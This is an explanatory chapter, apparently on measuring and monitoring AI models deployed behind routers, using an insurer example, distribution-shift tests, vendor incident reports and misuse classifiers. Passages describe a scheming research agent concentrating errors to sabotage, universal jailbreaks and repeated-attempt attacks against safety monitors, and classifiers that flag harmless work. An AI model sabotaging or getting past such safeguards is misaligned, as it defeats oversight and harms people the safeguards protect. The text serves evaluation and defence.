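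An operator with only old records must assume that they contain everything that affected both the choice of handler and the outcome. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, call it an open question whether the prompt and other logged information are enough. The assumption is most plausible when software does all the routing from recorded inputs. It fails if customers can ask for a person and those with the most complicated cases tend to do so. A random check avoids the assumption because the customer's reasons don't affect which requests are selected.

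### Showing the answer or running it unseen

The insurer can run its 600 checks by sending customers the assistant's answers instead of the paralegal's, or by sending the paralegal's answers as usual and storing the assistant's for grading.

The first way exposes customers to the risk that routing was meant to remove. If the safer handling fails on 5% of these requests, 600 customers would receive about 66 wrong answers instead of 30. Parallel runs that customers don't see avoid those 36 extra wrong answers, but they require some extra computing and produce a second answer to grade.

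The graders must judge the assistant's answer independently. If they treat the paralegal's answer as correct, her mistakes will count against the assistant. For example, if the assistant errs on 11% of yes-or-no questions and the paralegal independently errs on 5%, they will disagree on about 15% (0.11 × 0.95 + 0.89 × 0.05), and the assistant will appear to fail 15% of the time. The paralegal also should not see the assistant's draft, since she might copy its errors.

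An answer that nobody sees has no consequences to measure. D'Amour calls a system "offline" when nobody acts on its decisions. Its recommendation is available for every past case, but the result of following it is known only where the live system made the same decision. For example, a stored recommendation to pay a claim without investigation doesn't show whether the customer would have sent more false claims afterwards. In a long conversation, an unseen run is informative only for the next reply, because the customer's later messages respond to what the paralegal wrote.

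When an expert can mark the answers, unseen runs are therefore the better default. Showing the assistant's answer is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and the insurer needs to know how customers react. For the distressed ChatGPT users in the previous section, only unseen runs seem defensible. OpenAI could generate the default model's reply to a random share of flagged messages, send users only the reasoning model's reply, and have clinicians grade both.

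### When the assistant must not act

Suppose the insurer considers letting its assistant cancel policies. A wrong cancellation could leave a customer uninsured when her house burns down, so the insurer can't run a live check. An unseen run would also cancel the policy if the assistant has working tools. Blocking the tool makes the run safe but usually ends it at the first blocked step, so the insurer doesn't learn what the assistant would have done next.

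It can still grade that first proposed action. It can also let the assistant finish the task in a copy of its systems with invented customers, or study the assistant's record on similar actions that staff can undo, such as drafting a cancellation letter. This evidence helps find faults but doesn't measure the failure rate on real cancellations. A copy may differ from the live system in ways that change the assistant's behaviour, as OpenAI found when its replays badly underestimated calculator hacking.

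The insurer should report these requests separately. If 500 of the month's 100,000 requests are cancellations that the assistant never attempts, their π is 0 and the weighted formula covers only the other 99,500. The 500 could add anything from 0 to 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. D'Amour, explaining results by Ben-Michael and colleagues, says the width of such a range depends on how many cases the live system turned down that the AI would have accepted. Grading more accepted cases doesn't narrow the range.

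### The low-stakes argument

Random checks find most failures after the harm is done. In his 2021 work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), Paul Christiano described when this is acceptable. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so that only average behaviour over a long period is important. When the kinds of requests change in such a situation, the system may do badly for a while, but its operator keeps collecting new cases and retraining it on them. The bad decisions made during this adjustment do little harm, even in total.

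Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions between collecting data and using the retrained system, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for total loss, measured against a system that always does what its developers intend, to be at most a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. The average loss per decision is then at most a constant times ρ*k*/√*T*. If a service handles 100 times as many requests while ρ and *k* stay the same, the limit on total loss is 10 times as high and the limit on average loss is a tenth of what it was.

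The proof requires an accurate measure of how bad each decision is and a mathematical property, convexity, that neural networks lack. Christiano expects networks to behave similarly, based on experience rather than proof. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps if reviewers can't understand what the system is doing.

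For the insurer's legal questions, where a wrong answer does about $400 of harm, random review and regular retraining are a reasonable plan. The same bound is useless if ρ is the value of the whole company. If graders read 1% of kept requests, a disastrous failure that happens once a month will appear in their sample about once every eight years, and retraining can't undo the harm.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use Christiano's argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their imagined system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. In training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The case has four claims:

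1. Training has taught the agent to debate well.
2. An agent that debates well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps its error rate at or below a limit ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim relies on random checks, on putting every answer and action through a debate, and on retraining the agent at regular intervals. For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. They then ask whether the agent could make enough errors for successful sabotage in one isolated run of perhaps 12 hours. They call the smallest such number *Z*. If a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, the expected number of bad actions is 10. That is reassuring if *Z* is 50, but not if a single bad action would be enough for sabotage.

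Even with *Z* at 50, the calculation depends on how the errors are spread. Over 100 such runs, an average error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions, and a scheming agent might save them all for a single run. The safety case also depends on how quickly retraining responds, and on resetting the agent's computers between runs so that it can't coordinate across them. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. One gap is that nobody yet knows how to show that an agent isn't holding back its best arguments during training.

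The third and fourth claims fail when one action can do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues suggest moving the check earlier, to examine candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They think this might repair the third claim but only part of the fourth, since a bad action that passes the check still takes effect. An insurer that let its assistant cancel policies would need to review every proposed cancellation in advance and measure that review's miss rate on cases built for the purpose.

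## When models, users or graders change

Random checks show how often the assistant fails now, but the figure can change from month to month. Suppose the insurer's overall failure rate rises from 3.6% to 4.55%. Leaving chance aside, at least three different changes could produce that rise:

| | Law's share of requests | Accounts | Billing | Medicines | Law | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
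| Before | 5% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 3.6% |
| New mix of requests | 10% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 4.55% |
| New failure rate on law | 5% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 39% | 4.55% |
| Stricter graders | 5% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 10.9% | 20.8% | 4.55% |

In the first case, customers ask more legal questions, and account requests fall from 60% to 55% of traffic, but the assistant is as good as before. In the second, a new insurance statute has made many of the assistant's legal answers out of date. In the third, new graders fail just under 1% of the answers that the old graders would have passed, perhaps because the answers leave out a phone number.

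The right response differs in each case. Suppose the insurer already sends all law requests to the paralegal. The new mix doubles her work to 10,000 requests a month but raises the accepted failure rate only from 2.7% to 2.8%. The new statute doesn't affect that rate, because the assistant no longer answers law requests. Stricter grading makes the rate appear to rise to 3.7%, although customers get the same answers as before.

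The failure rates for each request type help distinguish the three changes. Only stricter grading raises every rate, and it nearly doubles the rate for accounts, where almost every answer used to pass. To confirm that grading is stricter, the insurer can have the new graders mark old answers without seeing the old grades. They would fail nine or ten of the 964 answers that passed in the original sample of 1,000.

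### Reweighting for a new mix

The insurer can correct for a new mix of requests without grading any more answers. It weights each old grade by the type's new share of traffic divided by its old share, which is 2 for law, 0.917 for accounts and 1 for the other two types. The original sample had 6 failures on accounts and 10 on each of the other types, so the weighted count is 6 × 0.917 + 10 + 10 + 10 × 2 = 45.5 failures in 1,000, or 4.55%. The standard error rises from 0.57 to 0.75 percentage points because the estimate now depends more on the law grades, of which there are only 50.

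Reweighting fails for the other two changes because neither alters the mix of request types. Every weight is 1, so the estimate stays at 3.6%. Reweighting also fails for an entirely new request type, because none of the old grades are for requests of that type.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same idea to prediction ranges. Suppose the insurer's forecast of how long a claim will take is off by more than 20 days for 24% of law claims and 4% of others. A 20-day margin then covers 95% of claims when law makes up 5% of them, but only 94% when law makes up 10%. The weighted method sorts the held-out errors as before but counts each claim in proportion to its weight. It sets the margin at the smallest error for which claims with errors up to that size carry at least 95% of the total weight, including the new claim's own weight.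 After law's share rises from 5% to 10%, each law claim counts about twice as much as a non-law claim, so the margin grows beyond 20 days.

The guarantee requires the correct weights. With four request types, the insurer can calculate them from traffic counts. If the wording or difficulty of requests changes, it has to estimate the weights, usually with a classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones. Errors in those estimates weaken the guarantee.

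The method also assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its outcome does not. Other methods assume label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but the mix of inputs for each outcome does not. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that both assumptions are often unrealistic and that nobody can verify them. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, but mutations and vaccines may also change its symptoms, which violates both assumptions. The insurer could face a similar problem if a new statute prompted more legal questions and made the assistant's answers worse.

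A new mix of requests may also need a different routing rule. *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that routing tuned for one kind of work can be a poor choice for another. For instance, most chat prompts are short, while an agent's prompts grow with every turn as tool results accumulate.

### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't require the insurer to know what has changed. It adjusts the prediction range after each outcome. Let α be the share of claims that may fall outside their ranges, let α*ₜ* be the level the method uses for claim *t*, and let err*ₜ* be 1 if that claim falls outside its range and 0 if it doesn't. The next level is

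α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where γ sets the size of the steps. With α at 5% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. One miss therefore cancels 19 hits, and the level can stay steady only if about 5% of claims are misses.

The level also can't drift far. When it is below 0, the method uses an infinite range, which can't miss, and when it is above 1, the method uses an empty range, which always misses. Over *T* claims, the share of misses must therefore be within (0.95 + γ)/(γ*T*) of the 5% target. After 10,000 claims, the gap is less than one percentage point, no matter how the claims have changed.

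The guarantee covers only the average over time, so the ranges could still be wrong for most law claims. The method also keeps the miss rate steady by widening the ranges, so the insurer should track their width as well as the misses. If the forecasts get worse, customers may be told "between 5 and 90 days" instead of "between 20 and 40".

The method depends on outcomes, and late outcomes can skew its results. The insurer learns how long a claim took only when the claim closes, so the data includes the quickest claims first and may not include slow legal disputes for months. The assistant's answers to customers have outcomes only if someone grades the answers.

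### How long a rise goes unnoticed

Suppose the assistant's failure rate on account requests doubles from 1% to 2%, and the insurer grades a random 600 of them each month. It expects 6 failures in a normal month and 12 after the change. If it knows the old rate exactly, the binomial formula gives the effect of two alarm rules:

| Failures in a month that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of detecting the rise each month | Average time to detection | Wrong account answers by then |
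|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 40% | 65% | 1.5 months | 1,800 |
| 14 or more | 4% | 32% | 3.2 months | 3,800 |

The first rule is a standard test with an error rate below 5%, but the insurer would run it 12 times a year, so false alarms would be common. The second rule allows for the repeated tests and takes about twice as long to detect the rise. Half of the wrong answers in the last column would have occurred anyway, so under the second rule the delay accounts for about 1,900 of them. The second rule also has a 10% chance of not detecting the rise within six months.

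Grading 1,200 account requests a month would cut the average delay to about 1.6 months at a similar false-alarm rate. Large rises are much easier to detect. If the failure rate rose to 5%, the expected count would be 30, and the second rule would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first month.

In practice, the insurer also has to estimate the old rate. Its original sample had 6 failures in 600 account requests, with a 95% interval that ran up to 2.2%. The old rate may already have been 2%, so the insurer can't show that a new rate of 2% is a rise, however many new requests it grades. It could use a larger original sample or test against a fixed limit, such as 1%, instead of the old rate.

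### Tests that run continuously

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that an operator can check after every grade without increasing the chance of a false alarm. It has three parts:

1. An upper bound on the old failure rate, from a graded sample of fixed size.
2. A lower bound on the new failure rate, updated as grades arrive. With high probability, this bound is correct at every moment at once.
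3. A tolerance, which is the largest increase the operator is willing to ignore.

The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't offer this protection. When Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly checked one with a nominal error rate of 10% as data arrived, its false-alarm rate quickly exceeded 10%.

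The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, researchers took a network that had learned to read clean handwritten digits and gave it blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones. With the tolerance set at 10 percentage points, only shifting the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although it looked like the mildest change to a person. A test for any change in the images would have raised alarms for the harmless changes too. For the same reason, an insurer whose customers began writing longer messages would test whether failures had increased rather than whether requests had changed.

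The test allows the failure rate to drift, but it tracks the average rate since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. Suppose account requests fail 1% of the time for a year and 2% after that, and the tolerance is half a percentage point. The average takes another full year at 2% to reach 1.5%. The insurer can avoid this delay by starting a new test at regular intervals and acting on the first alarm from any of them. But false alarms then become inevitable in the long run, so it controls the average time between them instead of the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful changes and finds that the expected delay varies inversely with the size of the increase in risk.

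Newer versions are designed to need fewer human grades. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply prediction-powered inference to this test, which supplements a few human labels with many machine labels. They tried it on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. Each step supplied one question with a true label and 15 without. After 200 steps the questions became harder, and at step 280 the average failure rate exceeded the limit. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on the true labels alone.

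The method therefore saved about 30 human labels but used some 7,500 machine labels. A stronger labelling model helped more, and the alarm then came as early as about step 450. These delays were measured at a lenient setting that allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and stricter settings would take longer. The method still suits an operator whose automated grader may change, because it uses fresh human labels at every step.

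A 2025 method by Schirmer and colleagues needs no human labels during monitoring, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how often the model that supplies the labels is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on images with increasing noise, it raised no alarm during the experiment, while the two methods with human labels raised one 160 and 200 steps after the limit was passed. Such a method may be useful as an early warning, but the insurer shouldn't replace its random grading with it.

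### Services that change under the same name

An operator who rents a model may not learn that it has changed. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that later that year users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse over time, and that the company denied significantly changing its models after release.

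Answers can get worse even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on August 5, when software sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change sent more traffic to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third disrupted how the software chose each next word. Willison quotes a notice that a faulty update degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours in August.

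Anthropic's tests didn't detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the live service.

The first fault would have been hard to detect with random grading too. Suppose the insurer's assistant had the same fault, and requests sent to the wrong servers failed 20% of the time instead of 3.6%. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall failure rate would rise to only 3.7%. If 16% were affected, it would rise to 6.2%, which a monthly sample of 1,000 would probably reveal. If the insurer recorded which server handled each request, it could grade 100 requests from the wrong servers and 100 from the others, and expect about 20 failures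 in the first group and about four in the second.

An average also hides how unevenly such faults affect customers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received many bad answers while most noticed nothing.

A similar episode followed in 2026, this time because of changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

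| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting | March 4 | April 7 |
| A fault that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
| An instruction to keep its messages short | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks and found no decline. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models. If the drop was three percentage points, for example from 80% to 77%, a comparison of two separate samples would need about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller test sets are more likely to miss a decline of that size, so finding no decline is weak evidence that a change is harmless.

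### What to measure again

Even a one-line change to the instructions for the insurer's assistant creates a new version, and the old failure rates may not apply to it. The amount of work that follows depends on which part of the system changed.

| What changes | What to measure again | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, its instructions or its tools | Failure rates by type, the assessor's ranking, the threshold and the automated grader's error rates | The held-out requests and the paralegal's results |
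| Assessor | The threshold, coverage and the paralegal's failure rate on the requests she now receives | Existing grades of the assistant's answers |
| Safer handling | Its failure rate, cost and delay on routed requests | The accepted failure rate |
| Graders or their standard | Every failure rate, and the threshold that depends on them | Stored answers, which the new graders can mark |

A new assessor needs the least work. The insurer already graded 3,000 requests when it set the threshold, so it can score those requests with the new assessor and rerun the threshold test without any new grades. This works only if the new assessor was not trained on those grades.

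Replacing the assistant takes much more work. The insurer can reuse the same 3,000 requests, but graders have to mark the new assistant's answers. If a small change to the assistant's instructions leaves most answers identical, graders need to mark only the ones that differ. This mostly helps with short answers, because a model rarely repeats a long one exactly. If engineers use the results to choose between versions, the insurer also needs a fresh sample for the final estimate.

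The new model may make the old assessor useless even if the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose the new model also fails on 3.6% of requests, but its failures are now on requests that the old assessor rated safe. The failure rate among accepted requests would rise.

After the 2026 episode, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every model for each change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually. An insurer introducing a new version gradually could learn more by choosing at random which customers get it first. If grading is also blind, as in the paralegal's trial, new customers or stricter grading can't explain a difference in failure rates, because either would affect both versions.

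### Predicting a new model's failures from a few tests

A company that often replaces its model would like to reuse what it learned from earlier ones. *100 instances is all you need* proposes a general assessor for this purpose. It learns from the results of many earlier models, each described by which questions it answered correctly in a small reference set. The operator tests a new model only on the reference set, and the assessor uses those results and the text of any other question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

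The researchers tested this on two collections of questions. The first had 37,529 questions with results from 14 OpenAI models, and the assessor learned only from older models before predicting the success of GPT-4 versions. The second had 4,285 questions with results from 30 models from several companies. Performance stopped improving at about 100 reference questions, and choosing them at random worked as well as more elaborate methods. On familiar kinds of questions, the general assessor was only slightly worse than one built for the new model alone. On the larger collection, that specialized assessor needed the new model's results on more than 26,000 questions.

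Predictions were generally poor on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and no method was consistently best. The general assessor sometimes did worse than simpler assessors that ignored either the new model's results or the earlier models' results. Even the assessor built for the new model did badly on some groups. The researchers held out several subjects in turn. They name arithmetic as one subject that remained fairly predictable, but they don't say the same of the legal questions.

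The demand levels that Zhou and colleagues later developed might help here, because they transferred to new benchmarks better than question wording did.

But the general assessor requires grades for many earlier assistants on the insurer's own requests, which an insurer is unlikely to have. It could still use 100 reference requests to reject a bad replacement quickly, but not to approve a good one, because even 100 correct answers would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

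## When users try to defeat the routing

New laws and faulty servers change the insurer's failure rates by accident, but fraudsters do it on purpose. Suppose the insurer adds a misuse classifier, separate from its assessor, to catch requests like the one about passing off an old back injury as new. Among the fraudulent requests in its ordinary traffic, the classifier misses only one in 1,000. That low miss rate doesn't limit how often a determined fraudster gets through:

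1. A random sample measures the miss rate for the mix of fraudulent requests that people happened to send during the sampling period.
2. An attacker chooses what to send and learns from each reply what to try next.
3. An attacker's requests may therefore be very unlike the sampled ones, and the classifier may miss them far more often.

For example, the classifier might catch every fraudulent request except those in one unusual style, and miss half of those. If 0.2% of the sampled fraudulent requests use that style, the measured miss rate is 0.2% × 50%, or 0.1%. A fraudster who discovers the style and always uses it gets through half the time.

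A larger sample would only measure the same mix of requests more precisely. Reweighting the old grades wouldn't help either, because the insurer would have to know in advance which styles attackers will use. The requests also aren't exchangeable, since an attacker's next request depends on the last reply. Research has found that attackers can also manipulate routers that choose between models.

### Repeated attempts

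An attacker who never finds a better wording can still get through by trying many times. If the classifier misses each attempt independently with probability *m*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and 2,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. If the classifier always gives the same text the same score, sending one request 2,000 times leaves the chance of success at 0.1%. If the attacker learns from each block, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and the chance that at least one does may approach 100%. An attacker who succeeds can also reuse or share the wording until the insurer notices.

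Repeating an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, with a monitor that blocked harmful and high-risk cybersecurity content. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), AISI took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. With 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded at least once on 77.8% of the requests in a test set.

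If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance was 0.75%, and a test with one try per request would have shown the monitor stopping more than 99% of attacks. But the published 77.8% could also mean that the jailbreak worked immediately on most requests and never on the rest.

### Claude Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model

Some companies send suspected misuse to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

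A false alarm matters less when the request goes to a fallback model than when it is refused, because the user still gets an answer. Under the cost rule, this justifies a lower threshold. But the fallback prevents harm only if the weaker model can't do the harmful task or refuses to.

The 5% figure counts sessions rather than requests and includes correct flags, so it is not a false-alarm rate. If every session had 20 harmless requests and the classifiers independently flagged 0.25% of them, about 5% of sessions would include a fallback. The rate also differs greatly between users, since at launch Fable 5 fell back on most biology and chemistry requests. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that after one flag, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to request the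 fallback on every call, or a flagged request gets a refusal.

Anthropic initially hid a fourth safeguard from users. It covered work on frontier language models, such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips (Willison, 2026). Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic limited its effectiveness. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, as Willison noted on June 11. In a changelog entry of the same date in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier version of the document described the initial safeguard.

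Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for an attacker to learn from replies. But it also keeps honest users from knowing whether a poor answer came from the safeguard or from the model's limits, so they can't report false alarms. A researcher who graded Fable 5 on requests that triggered a hidden safeguard would have unknowingly measured a weakened system.

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same, so falling back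 to a weaker model for those requests would have prevented little.

Anthropic attributes the limited damage to a safety margin, which it creates by deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless. Suppose harmful requests have risk scores of at least 0.8 and a trick lowers every score by 0.2. A harmful request that scored 0.8 now scores 0.6, so it gets past a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 still blocks it, and the trick lets through only requests that used to score between 0.3 and 0.5, which are probably harmless. The margin can't guarantee safety because nobody knows how far a clever rewording could lower a score.

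Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Because the company trained the classifier to stop this technique, the result provides little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguard by rewriting the rules for what the classifier flags, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could answer more questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

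A drop in fallbacks can come from a better classifier, a looser threshold or both. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from risky ones and still "generally" triggers on the risky ones. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier missed risky requests before or after the change, so the 85% drop shows that honest users benefited, but not whether protection got better or worse.

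Anthropic has continued to reduce fallbacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that from September some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also quotes the founder of a routing company, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks, counting both correct and mistaken ones, than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, and that flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

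### OpenAI's rerouting and extra checks

OpenAI introduced a similar fallback four months before Anthropic, sending some high-risk cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. A fast classifier first flags cybersecurity content, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower reasoning model then assesses how dangerous the flagged content is.

OpenAI tested the second stage on examples chosen for their difficulty, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. It caught 77.8% of the user prompts that it should have flagged, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. For the model's replies, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. These results don't show how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic.

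OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the system may reroute legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Some checks initially applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

For GPT-5.6, by contrast, OpenAI says an extra automated check can delay an answer. If the answer is safe, it continues. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. While waiting, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says it won't make that switch without telling the user.

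| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, frontier AI development | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and biology |
| Usual result of a flag | A weaker model answers | GPT-5.2 answers some high-risk requests | An extra check, then an answer or a block |
| What the user sees | A notice, after the June change | A notice, at first only in some versions of the software | A message during the check |

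The extra check is better for honest users if it is accurate, because they wait longer but still get the stronger model's answer. But a user whose recent requests look risky may face the check on every request for a while, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them. Suppose it also flags 0.4% of harmless requests, the false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's auto mode. A million requests, or ten months of the insurer's traffic, would then produce these results:

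| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 4,000 | 995,900 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 4,095 | 995,905 |

Only 95 of the 4,095 flags, about 2%, are right. Catching every harmful request would barely raise that percentage. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If flagged requests go to a slightly weaker model, about 42 customers get a worse answer for each harmful request caught. If the insurer cancels a policy after a single flag, it punishes about 42 honest customers for each fraudster. An operator therefore needs much stronger evidence for a severe response than for switching to a weaker model.

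A second check can increase the share of flags that are correct. If it confirms 90% of the correct flags and only 2% of the wrong ones, about 86 correct flags and 80 wrong ones remain. Slightly more than half are now correct, but the system catches 86% of harmful requests instead of 95%.

The 95% would be hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 5% of harmful requests, the insurer would need to test the classifier on 59 harmful requests without a miss. Finding that many would take a random sample of about 590,000 requests. In practice, operators often compare one classifier with another instead. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. On Fable 5, the system found 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive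 classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Neither figure accounts for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

The reported false-positive rate was 1%. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct. That many false flags may be tolerable because the system only marks conversations for investigation and doesn't block them.

A review at Anthropic shows that few flags may point to real misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the affected chats for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts and found no clearly concerning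 misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses. The review can't show how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed, and contractors may behave differently from the public.

### Tests by outside attackers

The insurer should test its classifier with people who are trying to defeat it. The developers should not know these testers, because they might have tuned the classifier against the testers' favourite methods. The insurer should also count attackers rather than requests, because one person who fails 1,000 times may have repeated the same bad idea. If 60 attackers were picked at random from a defined group and none succeeded within a week, the rule of three would suggest that at most about 5% of that group could succeed in that time.

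That bound doesn't cover more skilled attackers or longer attempts. OpenAI's testers found six complete universal jailbreaks of the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor in 1,375 hours, an average of one every 229 hours, and the company observed that more skilled groups found them faster. Testers in Anthropic's outside bug bounty for Fable 5 found none in over 1,000 hours, but if discoveries occurred at a constant average rate, that result would still be compatible with about one every 330 hours. AISI also made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test. The OpenAI and Anthropic results aren't directly comparable because the systems and testers differed.

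Another outside partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is useful evidence that the model resists attackers who copy known methods, but developers can train against any public technique. For the same reason, once the insurer uses outside attacks to improve its classifier, it needs new attackers for the next test. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make attacks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone can use them widely.

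### Account limits, charges and identity checks

Limiting attempts can help even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through. An attacker who can make 2,000 attempts has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. If accounts lose access after three blocked requests, an attacker with one account has about a 0.3% chance, and would need about 667 accounts to make 2,000 attempts.

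Account limits also use more evidence than a single flag. Suppose an account reaches its limit after three flags in a month. If a typical customer sends 100 requests a month and the classifier independently flags 0.4% of them, the chance of reaching the limit is about 0.8%. But some customers trigger more false alarms than others. A security researcher who sends the same number of legitimate requests, 5% of which are flagged, would have an 88% chance of reaching it.

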